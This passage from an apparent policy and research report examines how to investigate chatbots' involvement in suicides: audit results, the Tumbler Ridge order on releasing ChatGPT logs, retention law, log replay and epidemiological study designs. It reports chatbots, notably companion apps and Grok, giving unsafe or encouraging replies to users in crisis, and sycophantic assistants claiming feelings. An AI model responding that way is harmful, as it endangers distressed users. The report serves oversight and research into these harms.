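| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Chatbots sometimes recognised a crisis but responded unsafely. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85 per cent of its conversations but scored about as badly as the companion apps. Grok and the companion apps also behaved worse when the simulated user was planning suicide, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved better.

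The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably too large to be measurement error, but the exact percentages are less certain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but Liao and colleagues don't report checking GPT-5.4's individual judgements against human ones, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as one of the safest products in the table. The simulated users also stayed for all 20 turns however the chatbot treated them, whereas a real person might close the app after the first cruel reply, or be deeply hurt by it.

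## Chat records: the Tumbler Ridge order and the rules on keeping and disclosing logs

Researchers can audit a chatbot with messages they wrote themselves, but an inquiry into a particular death needs the messages the dead person sent, and the company often holds the only complete copy. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court for the Northern District of California refused to let OpenAI keep secret the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an eighteen-year-old who killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The order is relevant here because it deals with who may see a dead user's chat log. The lawsuits concern Van Rootselaar's attack on other people, and the judge did not rule on what caused it.

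Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping the conversations sealed: the continuing police investigation, the province's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when online services may disclose their users' messages. Judge Corley found none of these sufficient. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley called OpenAI's reference to privacy law "vague" and noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more that the request was pending. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, and thought a blanket seal particularly inappropriate when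 the press had already published many of the messages.

The lack of privacy objections is less significant than it seems, because the people most likely to object were Van Rootselaar, who was dead, and her mother, whom she had killed. After most suicides, some close relatives survive, but they may be the plaintiffs and may want to publish things the dead person would have wanted to keep private.

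Corley allowed the narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested. The release, set for 8 December, leaves out conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" about explosives or other weapons. The parties must meet within 14 days to decide how to file those under seal. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, adds that some names stay hidden for safety reasons. Corley refused to redact possible sexual content, because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

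The same approach would suit a suicide case fairly well. A court could publish the replies that encouraged or discouraged the user and withhold details of the method, which might also reduce the risk of contagion. In *Raine*, that would let outsiders check both sides' interpretations of the log.

### Getting hold of a dead user's chat log

The order concerned logs that the court already had. Families who do not have the log can get it most easily if they know the password, as Leo Barber's parents believed they did. Otherwise, they depend on the company. The blog veda.ng describes the case of John Ajemian, who died in a bicycle accident in 2006 without a will. His siblings asked Yahoo for his email, and Yahoo refused, citing the Stored Communications Act. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the Act allowed Yahoo to give the messages to his personal representatives, who could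 consent on his behalf, but the court did not require Yahoo to do so. Many states have since passed laws on digital estates, but according to the blog, these do little to help families get chat logs unless the user left specific permission, and ChatGPT has no setting for naming someone to receive them.

American police can search a phone or get a warrant for the company's records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a 2025 warrant in which investigators who did not know the suspect's name identified the account by the wording of two prompts. OpenAI may therefore be able to find a conversation from a fragment of its text, which could help when a family has a screenshot but no account details. But a warrant requires probable cause, and a suicide may give police no crime to investigate. Canadian police can take a first step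 more quickly because they can order a company to preserve data without going to a judge, as Lee explains, but they too must suspect an offence.

OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on government requests that it will disclose user data in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The emergency provision no longer applies once the person has died. The policy does not cover requests from users or from people involved in lawsuits.

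In Britain, section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom help a coroner by requiring information about a dead child's use of an online service. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a power to make companies keep such data while the coroner investigates. Neither power covers adults. The 2023 Act, as passed, regulates search services and services where users can see one another's content, so a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time may fall outside it. A company based abroad may still say that American law forbids disclosure, as Google did over Leo Barber's data.

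Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) notes that the Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. It predicted that courts would treat chatbots like email and social media, and would refuse to enforce subpoenas to chatbot companies for logs. But the Act does not excuse the parties to a lawsuit from producing messages they control. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), the city had to authorise a pager company to release stored text messages. A bereaved family suing OpenAI is in a fairly good position because OpenAI is a party and the estate can consent to disclosure. A hospital sued over a suicide would find it harder to get the patient's chat log from a chatbot company that is not a party to the case, and would probably need the family's consent.

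These limits apply only if the Act covers chatbots. Colorado Lawyer said it probably does, since chatbot companies both transmit and store messages, but found no reported decision directly on the question. The California Court of Appeal had taken a narrower view of the Act in a murder case, holding that Meta and Snap fell outside it because they could access and use their customers' data for their own business. That reasoning might well extend to OpenAI, which uses some consumers' chats to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

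The digital rights group EFF urged the Supreme Court of California to overrule that decision, warning that it would let companies give users' messages to other businesses. This is a serious objection, because a ruling that helped bereaved families could also remove protection from living users. But Corley found only that OpenAI had failed to show in this case that the Act applied, and the company could make a better argument in a later one.

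Even a complete log covers only part of the evidence about cause. In September 2026, OpenAI asked to move the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits to Canada. It argued that the shooter's mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence about causation were in British Columbia, where a California court could not compel witnesses (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in moving the lawsuits, but the difficulty of obtaining this evidence from California is real.

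### Reports to public agencies

Some new laws make companies report to the authorities, but the reports will be of limited use in explaining a particular death. SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report from 1 July 2027. Operators must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe how they respond to suicidal thoughts, but they may not include personal information.

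That is sensible for a public report, but the total would not show whether a particular person received a referral. A hundred referrals to one person would count the same as one referral each to a hundred people. A rising total could mean that more users were in distress, that the software had become better at detecting distress, or that more people were using the product.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which a malfunction or other event involving an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or certain other harms. The word "indirectly" is broad enough to include a chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report each death as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal relationship, and no later than ten days after learning of the incident. Suspicion is a much lower standard than a coroner's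 balance of probabilities. But the company makes the first judgement about cause, and it often will not know that the user has died.

Article 73 is unlikely to apply to most chatbots soon. General assistants are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act does not give bereaved families a right to copies of these reports.

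Under Article 73, a provider may not alter the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would be worth copying elsewhere, because without it a company could replace its model the week after a death and make it impossible to test how the old one would have responded.

### What a complete log would contain

An export of the conversation may leave out much of what an investigator needs. A complete record would include:

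- The full text of every conversation, with times. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that grading only the last message misses where the pressure built up. The times also allow investigators to compare the conversation with calls, appointments and arguments at home.
- The exact model version. The same article describes OpenAI's test of conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. The name "GPT-5" alone would not tell an investigator which one the person had used.
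- The system instructions, which are hidden directions that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, had language models play both user and assistant in 23,400 conversations. Assistants told to go along with the user presented themselves as having feelings or opinions in about 15 percentage points more of their messages than neutral ones did.
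- Stored memories, meaning what the chatbot retained from earlier conversations. A reply that looks innocent by itself may have drawn on something the person confided weeks before.
- Deleted and temporary chats, or at least a record that they existed. Otherwise an investigator may mistake a deletion for a quiet night.
- Risk scores, with the date on which the software calculated them. Without the date, nobody can tell whether the company had the score before the death.
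- The warnings that appeared on the screen. An app may show a crisis number in a separate panel that is missing from the saved text, and a warning in the company's records may never have reached the user's phone.
- Any human review, including who read the conversation, when, and what they decided. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025 and later apologised for not alerting the police, so the record of that decision bears directly on what the company knew.

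Van Rootselaar opened another account after the ban, so investigators should also ask for every account linked to the person's devices, phone number and email addresses.

None of this would show the person's state of mind with certainty. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that two people can write similar things in very different states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. Someone who sent a few flat messages may therefore have been in greater immediate danger than someone whose log is full of distress.

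### Keeping chats and deleting them

OpenAI says that a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless the company must keep it for legal or security reasons. On another page, OpenAI says it may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days. If someone deletes a conversation on the night of their death, the family may have less than a month to find out that it existed and get somebody to preserve it.

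Companies could keep all chat logs for longer. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve all output that it would otherwise delete. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a second judge upheld the order that June. OpenAI objected that it would have to retain billions of conversations that users expected to disappear. The order shows that a court can require retention on this scale, but it is not evidence that companies should keep every user's conversations.

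The number of people affected is a strong argument against keeping every user's chats. At the American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, a company that kept them for a year would hold the records of about 7,100 people for each one who died by suicide (100,000/14). Most of those who died would probably have told the chatbot nothing relevant to their death. Hackers, abusive partners and the police might want to read the records of users who are still alive. The Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether users have a constitutional expectation of privacy in their chats.

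Long retention could also discourage people from asking for help. Most of the young people in McBain's survey who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it, and some of them might stop if they thought a parent or a court could read the conversation later. No one knows how many would stop. Some would talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which might be better for them, and others would talk to no one. People may also delete a chat to spare their family, and that wish may still deserve respect after they die.

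A reasonable compromise is to preserve the records after a death and seal them. Once a relative, coroner or police force notified the company, it would save a copy of the log, including any deleted chats it still had. Nobody could read the copy until a court or coroner allowed it. An independent custodian could hold it so that the company did not control evidence about its own conduct. This would affect very few living users. It would fail if nobody reported the death in time or knew which account to name, and companies would need to check reports because an abuser could falsely claim that someone had died.

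Another possibility is to keep conversations longer only if they have high risk scores. That would retain far less data, but it could miss important messages, such as the last image Adam Raine uploaded, which allegedly scored zero.

Removing names protects privacy in some lawsuits but would not work here, because a coroner has to know whose conversation it was. The copyright plaintiffs wanted 120 million chats and got a sample of 20 million without identifying details, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. They were looking for patterns across many users, so it did not matter who had written what.

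### Running the conversation again

A complete log makes it possible to replay a conversation. An investigator would:

1. Restore the conversation to the point just before the disputed reply, with the same model, instructions and memories.
2. Generate that reply many times, because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next.
3. Do the same with another model, or with the same model and a better safeguard.
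4. Have reviewers classify the replies without knowing which system produced them.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply in 30 of 100 runs and the version with the safeguard does so in 2 of 100. The harmful reply was then not a rare accident, and the safeguard would very probably have prevented it. If none of the 100 runs reproduces the reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A company therefore could not conclude that such a reply was practically impossible, especially if many users write similar messages.

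Replay requires the original model, so once a company has withdrawn the model, replay is possible only if the company kept a copy. Replay also requires the whole product because, as Cantor and colleagues found, a model may respond differently through the developers' interface than in the company's app. An outside expert who uses only the developers' interface may therefore be testing something the person never used.

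Replay cannot show what the person would have done. In the example, the version with the safeguard gives a better reply in 98 per cent of runs. If *q* is the probability that the person would have lived after receiving a better reply, then

probability that the safeguard would have prevented the death ≈ 0.98 × *q*.

A court that requires more than 50 per cent would need *q* to be above 51 per cent. Ten thousand more runs would make the 0.98 more precise but would not help estimate *q*. To estimate *q*, the court would have to look at what the person did after earlier replies, whether they had turned back before, and who else was within reach.

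The recorded conversation is also of little use after the first chatbot reply that is changed, because the person might have answered differently. An investigator could have another language model play the person from that point on, but Yan and colleagues give good reasons not to trust the result. They write that "generated transcripts are not evidence about real people", and their findings changed with the model that played the user. Describing the user as anxious about close relationships raised the share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind by 24 percentage points with one model and by less than 2 with another. An expert for either side could therefore choose the model whose results favored that side.

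The simulated users also barely reacted when the assistant became sycophantic. Yan and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe for people. They cite another study in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to real people than to simulated ones. If that holds for conversations about suicide, a simulated replay would tend to understate how much the chatbot's replies mattered.

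## Study designs that could measure a chatbot's effect on suicide

Researchers need data on real people to learn how they respond to a chatbot's replies, but a randomised trial with death as its outcome would need more than a million person-years. Observational studies could use what has already happened to users if researchers could link chat logs to records of deaths and hospital visits. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* contains the broadest published proposal, in which clinicians would report suspected episodes, patients would consent to donate their transcripts, and researchers would link both to admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records. The proposal does not specify a comparison group, and the choice of group determines what the linked records can show about cause.

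### Comparing people who died with people who lived

A case-control study starts from the outcome and looks back at what came before it. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for one on chatbots and suicide, so this example is hypothetical. Researchers would find users of one chatbot who had died by suicide or reached hospital after an attempt. They would match each one with four living users of the same chatbot who had the same age, sex, psychiatric history and record of earlier suicidal disclosures. They would then compare the replies that the two groups received in the 30 days before the death or attempt, using the same dates for the controls. With 500 cases and 2,000 controls, they would review 2,500 chat logs instead of following a million people.

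Matching on distress is essential, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 per cent of severely distressed users receive a harmful reply, because they write about suicide so often, and 1 per cent of other users do. Suppose also that these replies have no effect on anyone. If 800 of 1,000 people who died were severely distressed, 82 of the 1,000 received a harmful reply. If only 100 of 1,000 unmatched controls were severely distressed, 19 of the 1,000 did. This gives

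odds ratio = (82/918) / (19/981) ≈ 4.6.

The replies look very dangerous even though they had no effect. Among severely distressed users, 10 per cent of each group received such a reply, so the odds ratio is 1.

Matching on distress, however, removes part of the effect if the chatbot caused some of that distress. Suppose a chatbot tells a man for three weeks that his friends are tired of him, and he is hopeless by the last evening. If the researchers compare him with someone who was equally hopeless that evening for other reasons, they leave out whatever harm the chatbot did by making him hopeless.

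Researchers should therefore match on distress at the start of the period they are studying. But if that period is 30 days, a person may lose a job during it and get worse for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A one-day period leaves less time for that, but it leaves out any harm that built up earlier. Researchers could repeat the analysis with periods of 30 days, seven days and one day to see how much the result depends on the length.

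Donated transcripts would create a selection problem, because the cases would come from families who suspect the chatbot and the controls would come from contented users. Taking both groups from the company's complete records would avoid this.

Researchers would also have to classify the replies. They could start with the 28 codes that Moore and colleagues developed for chat logs, though agreement between that team's software and human raters was only moderate (a kappa of 0.57), and agreement among the raters was only slightly better (0.61). As in the antidepressant trials, errors that affect both groups equally would usually make a real effect look smaller.

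An odds ratio of 2 from a well-matched study would be good evidence that harmful replies raise the risk for people who are already suicidal. It would not show whether chatbots overall prevent more suicides than they cause, because everyone in the study used one.

### Comparing a person's last day with an earlier day

A case-crossover study compares each person with themselves at another time, which avoids the unrecorded differences between a person who died and even a closely matched control. *Independent and interactive effects of wet bulb globe temperature and air pollution* used this design to study suicides in Utah from 2000 to 2016. It compared heat and pollution on the day of each death with those on three or four other days in the same month that fell on the same day of the week. A person's childhood and genes, and the season, are the same on all these days, so they cannot confound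 the result.

Suppose, as an illustration, that researchers have the chat logs of 200 people who died by suicide. They compare each person's last day with the same weekday a week earlier. Sixty people had a suicide-related chat only on the last day, and 15 had one only on the comparison day. The other 125 had one on both days or on neither, so they do not affect the estimate:

odds ratio = 60 / 15 = 4.

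The 95 per cent interval is about 2.3 to 7.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a worsening crisis is a very likely one. Nobody in Utah made the weather hotter by feeling worse, whereas people who feel worse may well open a chatbot. The same 75 people could divide like this:

| Distress | Chat only on last day | Chat only on comparison day | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse on the last day | 50 | 5 | 10 |
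| Equal on both days | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Everyone | 60 | 15 | 4 |

The people whose distress was the same on both days were no more likely to have used the chatbot on the last day than on the other, which is what one would expect if it had no effect. But there were only 20 of them, and the interval around their odds ratio runs from about 0.4 to 2.4, so the researchers could not rule out a doubling of the risk.

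The Utah study could also use comparison days after the death, because weather can still be measured after a person dies. A chatbot study can use only earlier days, and if chatbot use is growing overall, those days will contain fewer chats for that reason alone. Data from living users can correct for this growth. If they were 1.3 times as likely to have such a chat on the later date, the odds ratio of 4 would fall to about 3.1.

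A better comparison uses some of the people the first analysis set aside. Suppose that 40 of the 125 wrote about suicide on both days and expressed about the same distress each time. Twelve of them received a harmful reply only on the last day, and four only on the comparison day, which gives an odds ratio of 3. The decision to open the app cannot explain this result, because all 40 opened it on both days. The confidence interval is roughly 1 to 9, so the study would need several times as many deaths to be convincing.

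The wording of a message affects the reply even when users are equally distressed, and someone who asks about a method may be closer to acting than someone who says they are tired of living. But a chatbot's replies also vary by chance. If the company had kept the original model, researchers could replay each message many times to estimate how often it produces a harmful reply. They could then compare users whose messages had the same chance of producing one, say 20 per cent, when only some of those users received one. Because chance decided which users did, comparing many of them would come close to the randomised trial that nobody could ethically run. This design is also an illustration, and it would work best for the first harmful reply, because everything the user writes afterwards may be a response to it.

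Chat logs contain no information about a person's distress on days when they didn't write. To fill this gap, Zuromski and colleagues propose studying living people. Researchers would follow high-risk adolescents, such as patients from a psychiatric ward, and survey them briefly several times a day about their mood, any suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for support. Participants could download and share their transcripts, or use a version of a public model run by the researchers. The second method would record everything automatically, but teenagers may write differently in a researcher's app. The study could show whether suicidal thoughts rose after particular chatbot replies, after accounting for how the person felt an hour earlier.

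### Releases, outages and the end of GPT-4o

A company sometimes changes what users receive for reasons unrelated to how those users feel. Researchers call this a natural experiment and often analyse it using difference-in-differences.

Suppose that a company adds a safeguard in one country in March and in another in June. In the first country, emergency visits by teenagers for suspected suicide attempts fall from 60 per 100,000 before March to 51 in the next three months. In the second, still without the safeguard, they fall from 50 to 47. The estimated effect is

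(51 − 60) − (47 − 50) = −6 visits per 100,000.

The second country's fall of three is used to estimate what would have happened in the first country without the safeguard. The countries can start at different rates, but the comparison assumes that without the safeguard both rates would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe whether this is true, but they can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months.

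*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this method on Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. The study measured the effect of access to the tool, whether or not people used it. A chatbot study should likewise measure the effect of access to a safeguard, because comparing people who trigger it with people who don't would bring back confounding by distress.

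Several things could undermine the comparison. A company may release a safeguard first where it has had the most complaints. It may include the safeguard in a new model that differs in many other ways, or publicise it along with news of a death. Users may also switch to another chatbot. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, some Italians got round the ban with virtual private networks. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of the ban's effect on software work, explains that this shrinks the estimated effect. If 30 per cent of users had kept their access, the measured effect would have been 70 per cent of the true one.

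A safeguard's effect would be far more diluted in national figures on suicide. If the chatbot's users account for a fifth of all attempts, a safeguard that prevents a tenth of their attempts will reduce the national total by only 2 per cent. Linking outcomes to individual accounts would help, and so would releasing the safeguard to accounts in random order.

Hospital data can be collected quickly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a national system that receives records from about 83 per cent of American emergency departments, usually within 24 hours of a visit, according to its *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*. For deaths in England, *Near to real time suspected suicide surveillance* (2026) gives monthly rates from police reports. These figures are less precise because the police do not identify every suspected suicide and some forces do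 not report every month.

Outages are useful for comparison because they are sudden and users do not choose them, but each is too short to reveal an effect on suicide deaths. Even among 100 million users, only about 38 suicides would be expected a day, so chance variation would hide an effect of 10 per cent, or about four deaths. Researchers would have to combine many outages or count emergency visits instead of deaths. An outage also shows only what happens when people lose the chatbot without warning, and some of them may have been relying on it at the time.

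Planned breaks last longer than outages. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 625 active American ChatGPT users, in which the control group gave up AI for only one day. Participants had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, and 84 per cent used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. People who depend on a chatbot to get through the night would probably not have signed up, so we can learn little from the results about how an outage would affect them.

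The most tempting natural experiment is the withdrawal of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after an outcry, then announced that developers would lose access in February 2026. Researchers could compare paying and non-paying users before and after the restoration. But the users most attached to GPT-4o had the most reason to pay, so the two groups might have diverged even without the restoration.

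Many users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* compares their reaction to its withdrawal with grief. If suicide attempts rose after the withdrawal, the loss might have caused the rise even if GPT-4o had been harming people while they used it. If attempts fell despite the loss, that would be stronger evidence against GPT-4o. Comparing only people who first signed up just before or just after the withdrawal would avoid most of the grief, but it would leave out the long relationships that worry people most.

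State laws on chatbots may provide further natural experiments because they take effect on different dates. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, most of the laws requiring protocols for suicidal users also require public reporting, typically of total referrals, as in California. Researchers would still need hospital or death records to measure self-harm and suicides. If companies apply the strictest state's rules nationwide, there will be no unaffected states to compare.

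### A chatbot question in death records

Surveillance means collecting the same facts about every death of a certain kind. Death registries already collect facts about other influences, which gives them a starting point for studying chatbots. Britain's *Suicide or Self-Harm (Including Alcohol or Substance Abuse) Supplementary Reporting Form* (2026), which child death reviewers complete, has boxes for TikTok, Instagram, Discord and upsetting programmes, with "13 Reasons Why" as the example. That group of boxes doesn't include one for chatbots, so a reviewer would probably have to record a chatbot's involvement under "involvement with the internet".

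As of early December 2026, no coroners' database, suicide registry or AI company appears to have announced a pilot of a standard chatbot question. Australia would be a good place to start, because the Coroners Court of Victoria maintains a register of suicides in the state and reviews newly reported deaths every day. Early entries would need updating, since Australia's suspected-suicide data are based on initial police reports and may change, as the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Suspected deaths by suicide* explains. In the United States, the question could be added to the National Center for Fatality Review and Prevention's *CDR Report Form*, which child death review teams use to pool information from several agencies.

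Investigators should record whether the person used a chatbot in the last 30 days, whether they discussed suicide or self-harm with it, and how the investigator knows. "No", "unknown" and "not asked" must be separate answers. Otherwise, a district where investigators don't ask will look like one where nobody uses chatbots.

Investigators would need to check devices and accounts as well as ask the family. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who kept her suicidal thoughts from her parents, her therapist and her best friend.

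Coroners would also all have to record the answer in the same way. A presentation on coroners' prevention reports, published by Government Events (2026), quotes the researcher Georgia Richards, whose team found that only one in five suicides in its study was in the official suicide category.

Researchers can also search the written summaries in existing records. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) groups the online activities linked to young people's suicides into themes. A similar search could look for chatbots, but it would find only the cases where the summary mentions one.

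Psychiatrists have begun by searching the records of living patients. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013 per cent) whose psychosis had reportedly worsened with chatbot use. That figure counts only patients whose clinicians wrote about the chatbot, so the true share could be much higher. The number of entries could also change because clinicians ask about chatbots more or less often, even if the amount of harm stays the same. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear rise in such entries in Danish psychiatric records, which may partly reflect growing staff awareness.

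### Grading how much a chatbot contributed

A yes-or-no box for chatbot use doesn't distinguish someone who asked for a recipe from someone whom the chatbot spent a night encouraging to die, so the record also needs a grade for how likely it is that the chatbot contributed. Reviewers of suspected drug reactions have used graded scales for decades. The best known, the Naranjo algorithm, asks ten questions, including some about timing and what happened when the patient stopped and restarted the drug. The total score classifies the drug as a definite, probable, possible or doubtful cause. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* warns that the standard tools take a long time to use and that their results vary between evaluators.

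Bergson and colleagues sorted their patients by the part the chatbot had played. It was an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the "object" of a delusion in six and a "catalyst" of new symptoms in three. No patient fitted the fourth category, "coauthor", and one fitted none of the four. Two raters agreed on 83 per cent of cases, but nobody has validated the categories clinically. The categories describe how a chatbot might have acted without grading the evidence for it, and calling a chatbot an "amplifier" means assuming that it made the patient worse.

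*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a more cautious approach, in which clinicians would record harmful outcomes that followed the use of a digital system, without assuming that it caused them. A scale for suicides could start from there and grade the evidence separately. Here is one possible version:

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cannot assess | Nobody obtained the chat log, or the cause of death is unknown |
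| Unlikely | The log contains nothing that bears on the death |
| Possible | The person discussed suicide shortly before dying, and a reply could have made a difference |
| Probable | A harmful reply came before a change in what the person said or did, and other events explain the change less well |

There is no "definite" grade, because the stop-and-restart check is impossible after a death. On the evidence reported from the inquests, Luca Cella Walker's death would count as "possible" and Charlotte Leader's as "cannot assess".

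These grades show only how sure the reviewer is that the chatbot contributed, so a separate entry should record how much it contributed. A third entry should record any signs that the chatbot helped the person, because otherwise the register could collect only evidence of harm.

Two reviewers should grade each log independently. To reduce hindsight bias, researchers could mix in logs from living users, each cut off at a random date, without telling the reviewers which users had died. If the reviewers graded a fifth of the living users' logs as "probable", the grade would be too easy to reach.

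A register could supply the cases for a case-control study and reveal a pattern early, such as several deaths rated "probable" after one model's release. But it could not measure the effect of chatbots on the suicide rate without a comparison group.

### Linking the records without exposing the users

The companies have the conversations, governments and hospitals have the outcomes, and neither can do the study alone. Families and coroners would have to help where an account is hard to identify. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends separating names from data, secure research environments and strict limits on access. In practice, the linkage could work as follows:

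1. The company sends names, birth dates and contact details, but no conversations, to an independent linkage centre.
2. The centre compares them with death and hospital records, selects cases and controls, and gives each person a random code.
3. The company receives one mixed list of cases and controls. It runs agreed software on their conversations and sends the results to a secure research environment under the codes.
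4. Researchers analyse the results there and may take out only totals that are large enough not to identify anybody.

The company would therefore not learn who had died, and the researchers would not learn anyone's name. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) provides a precedent for the third step. In that study, software made about 36 million classifications of more than three million conversations without anyone reading the conversations. For a study of suicide, people would still have to read a sample, under the same restrictions, to check the software.

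Linkage errors would matter a great deal because suicide is rare. Among 100,000 users, one would expect 14 suicides a year. If the centre wrongly linked one living user in 20,000 to a suicide, it would add five false cases, about a quarter of the new total. Many accounts contain only an email address and an invented name, so the centre would have to leave out doubtful matches and report how many there were.

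Consent is the hardest question. Bergson and colleagues' ethics board let them use existing medical notes without asking each patient. An ethics board might hesitate to allow the same for chat logs, because users did not write them for a doctor and may have told nobody else what they contain. Researchers could respect users' wishes by asking them in advance for permission to study their conversations if they die, but users who agree may differ from those who refuse.

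Studies need stronger protection from company influence than a promise not to interfere. Zuromski and colleagues note that chatbot companies develop both their products and the measures others use to judge them, and that data on whether users click on crisis resources stay inside the companies. Researchers should publish their plan before receiving any data, and the company should have no power to delay or veto the results. Companies could pay into a common fund run by a public research body, which would choose the researchers.

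Auditors would also have to check that the company had supplied all the data. They could open test accounts, hold conversations with known contents, and see whether those conversations appeared correctly classified in the research data. If the company did not know which accounts were tests, it would risk detection by leaving out damaging conversations.
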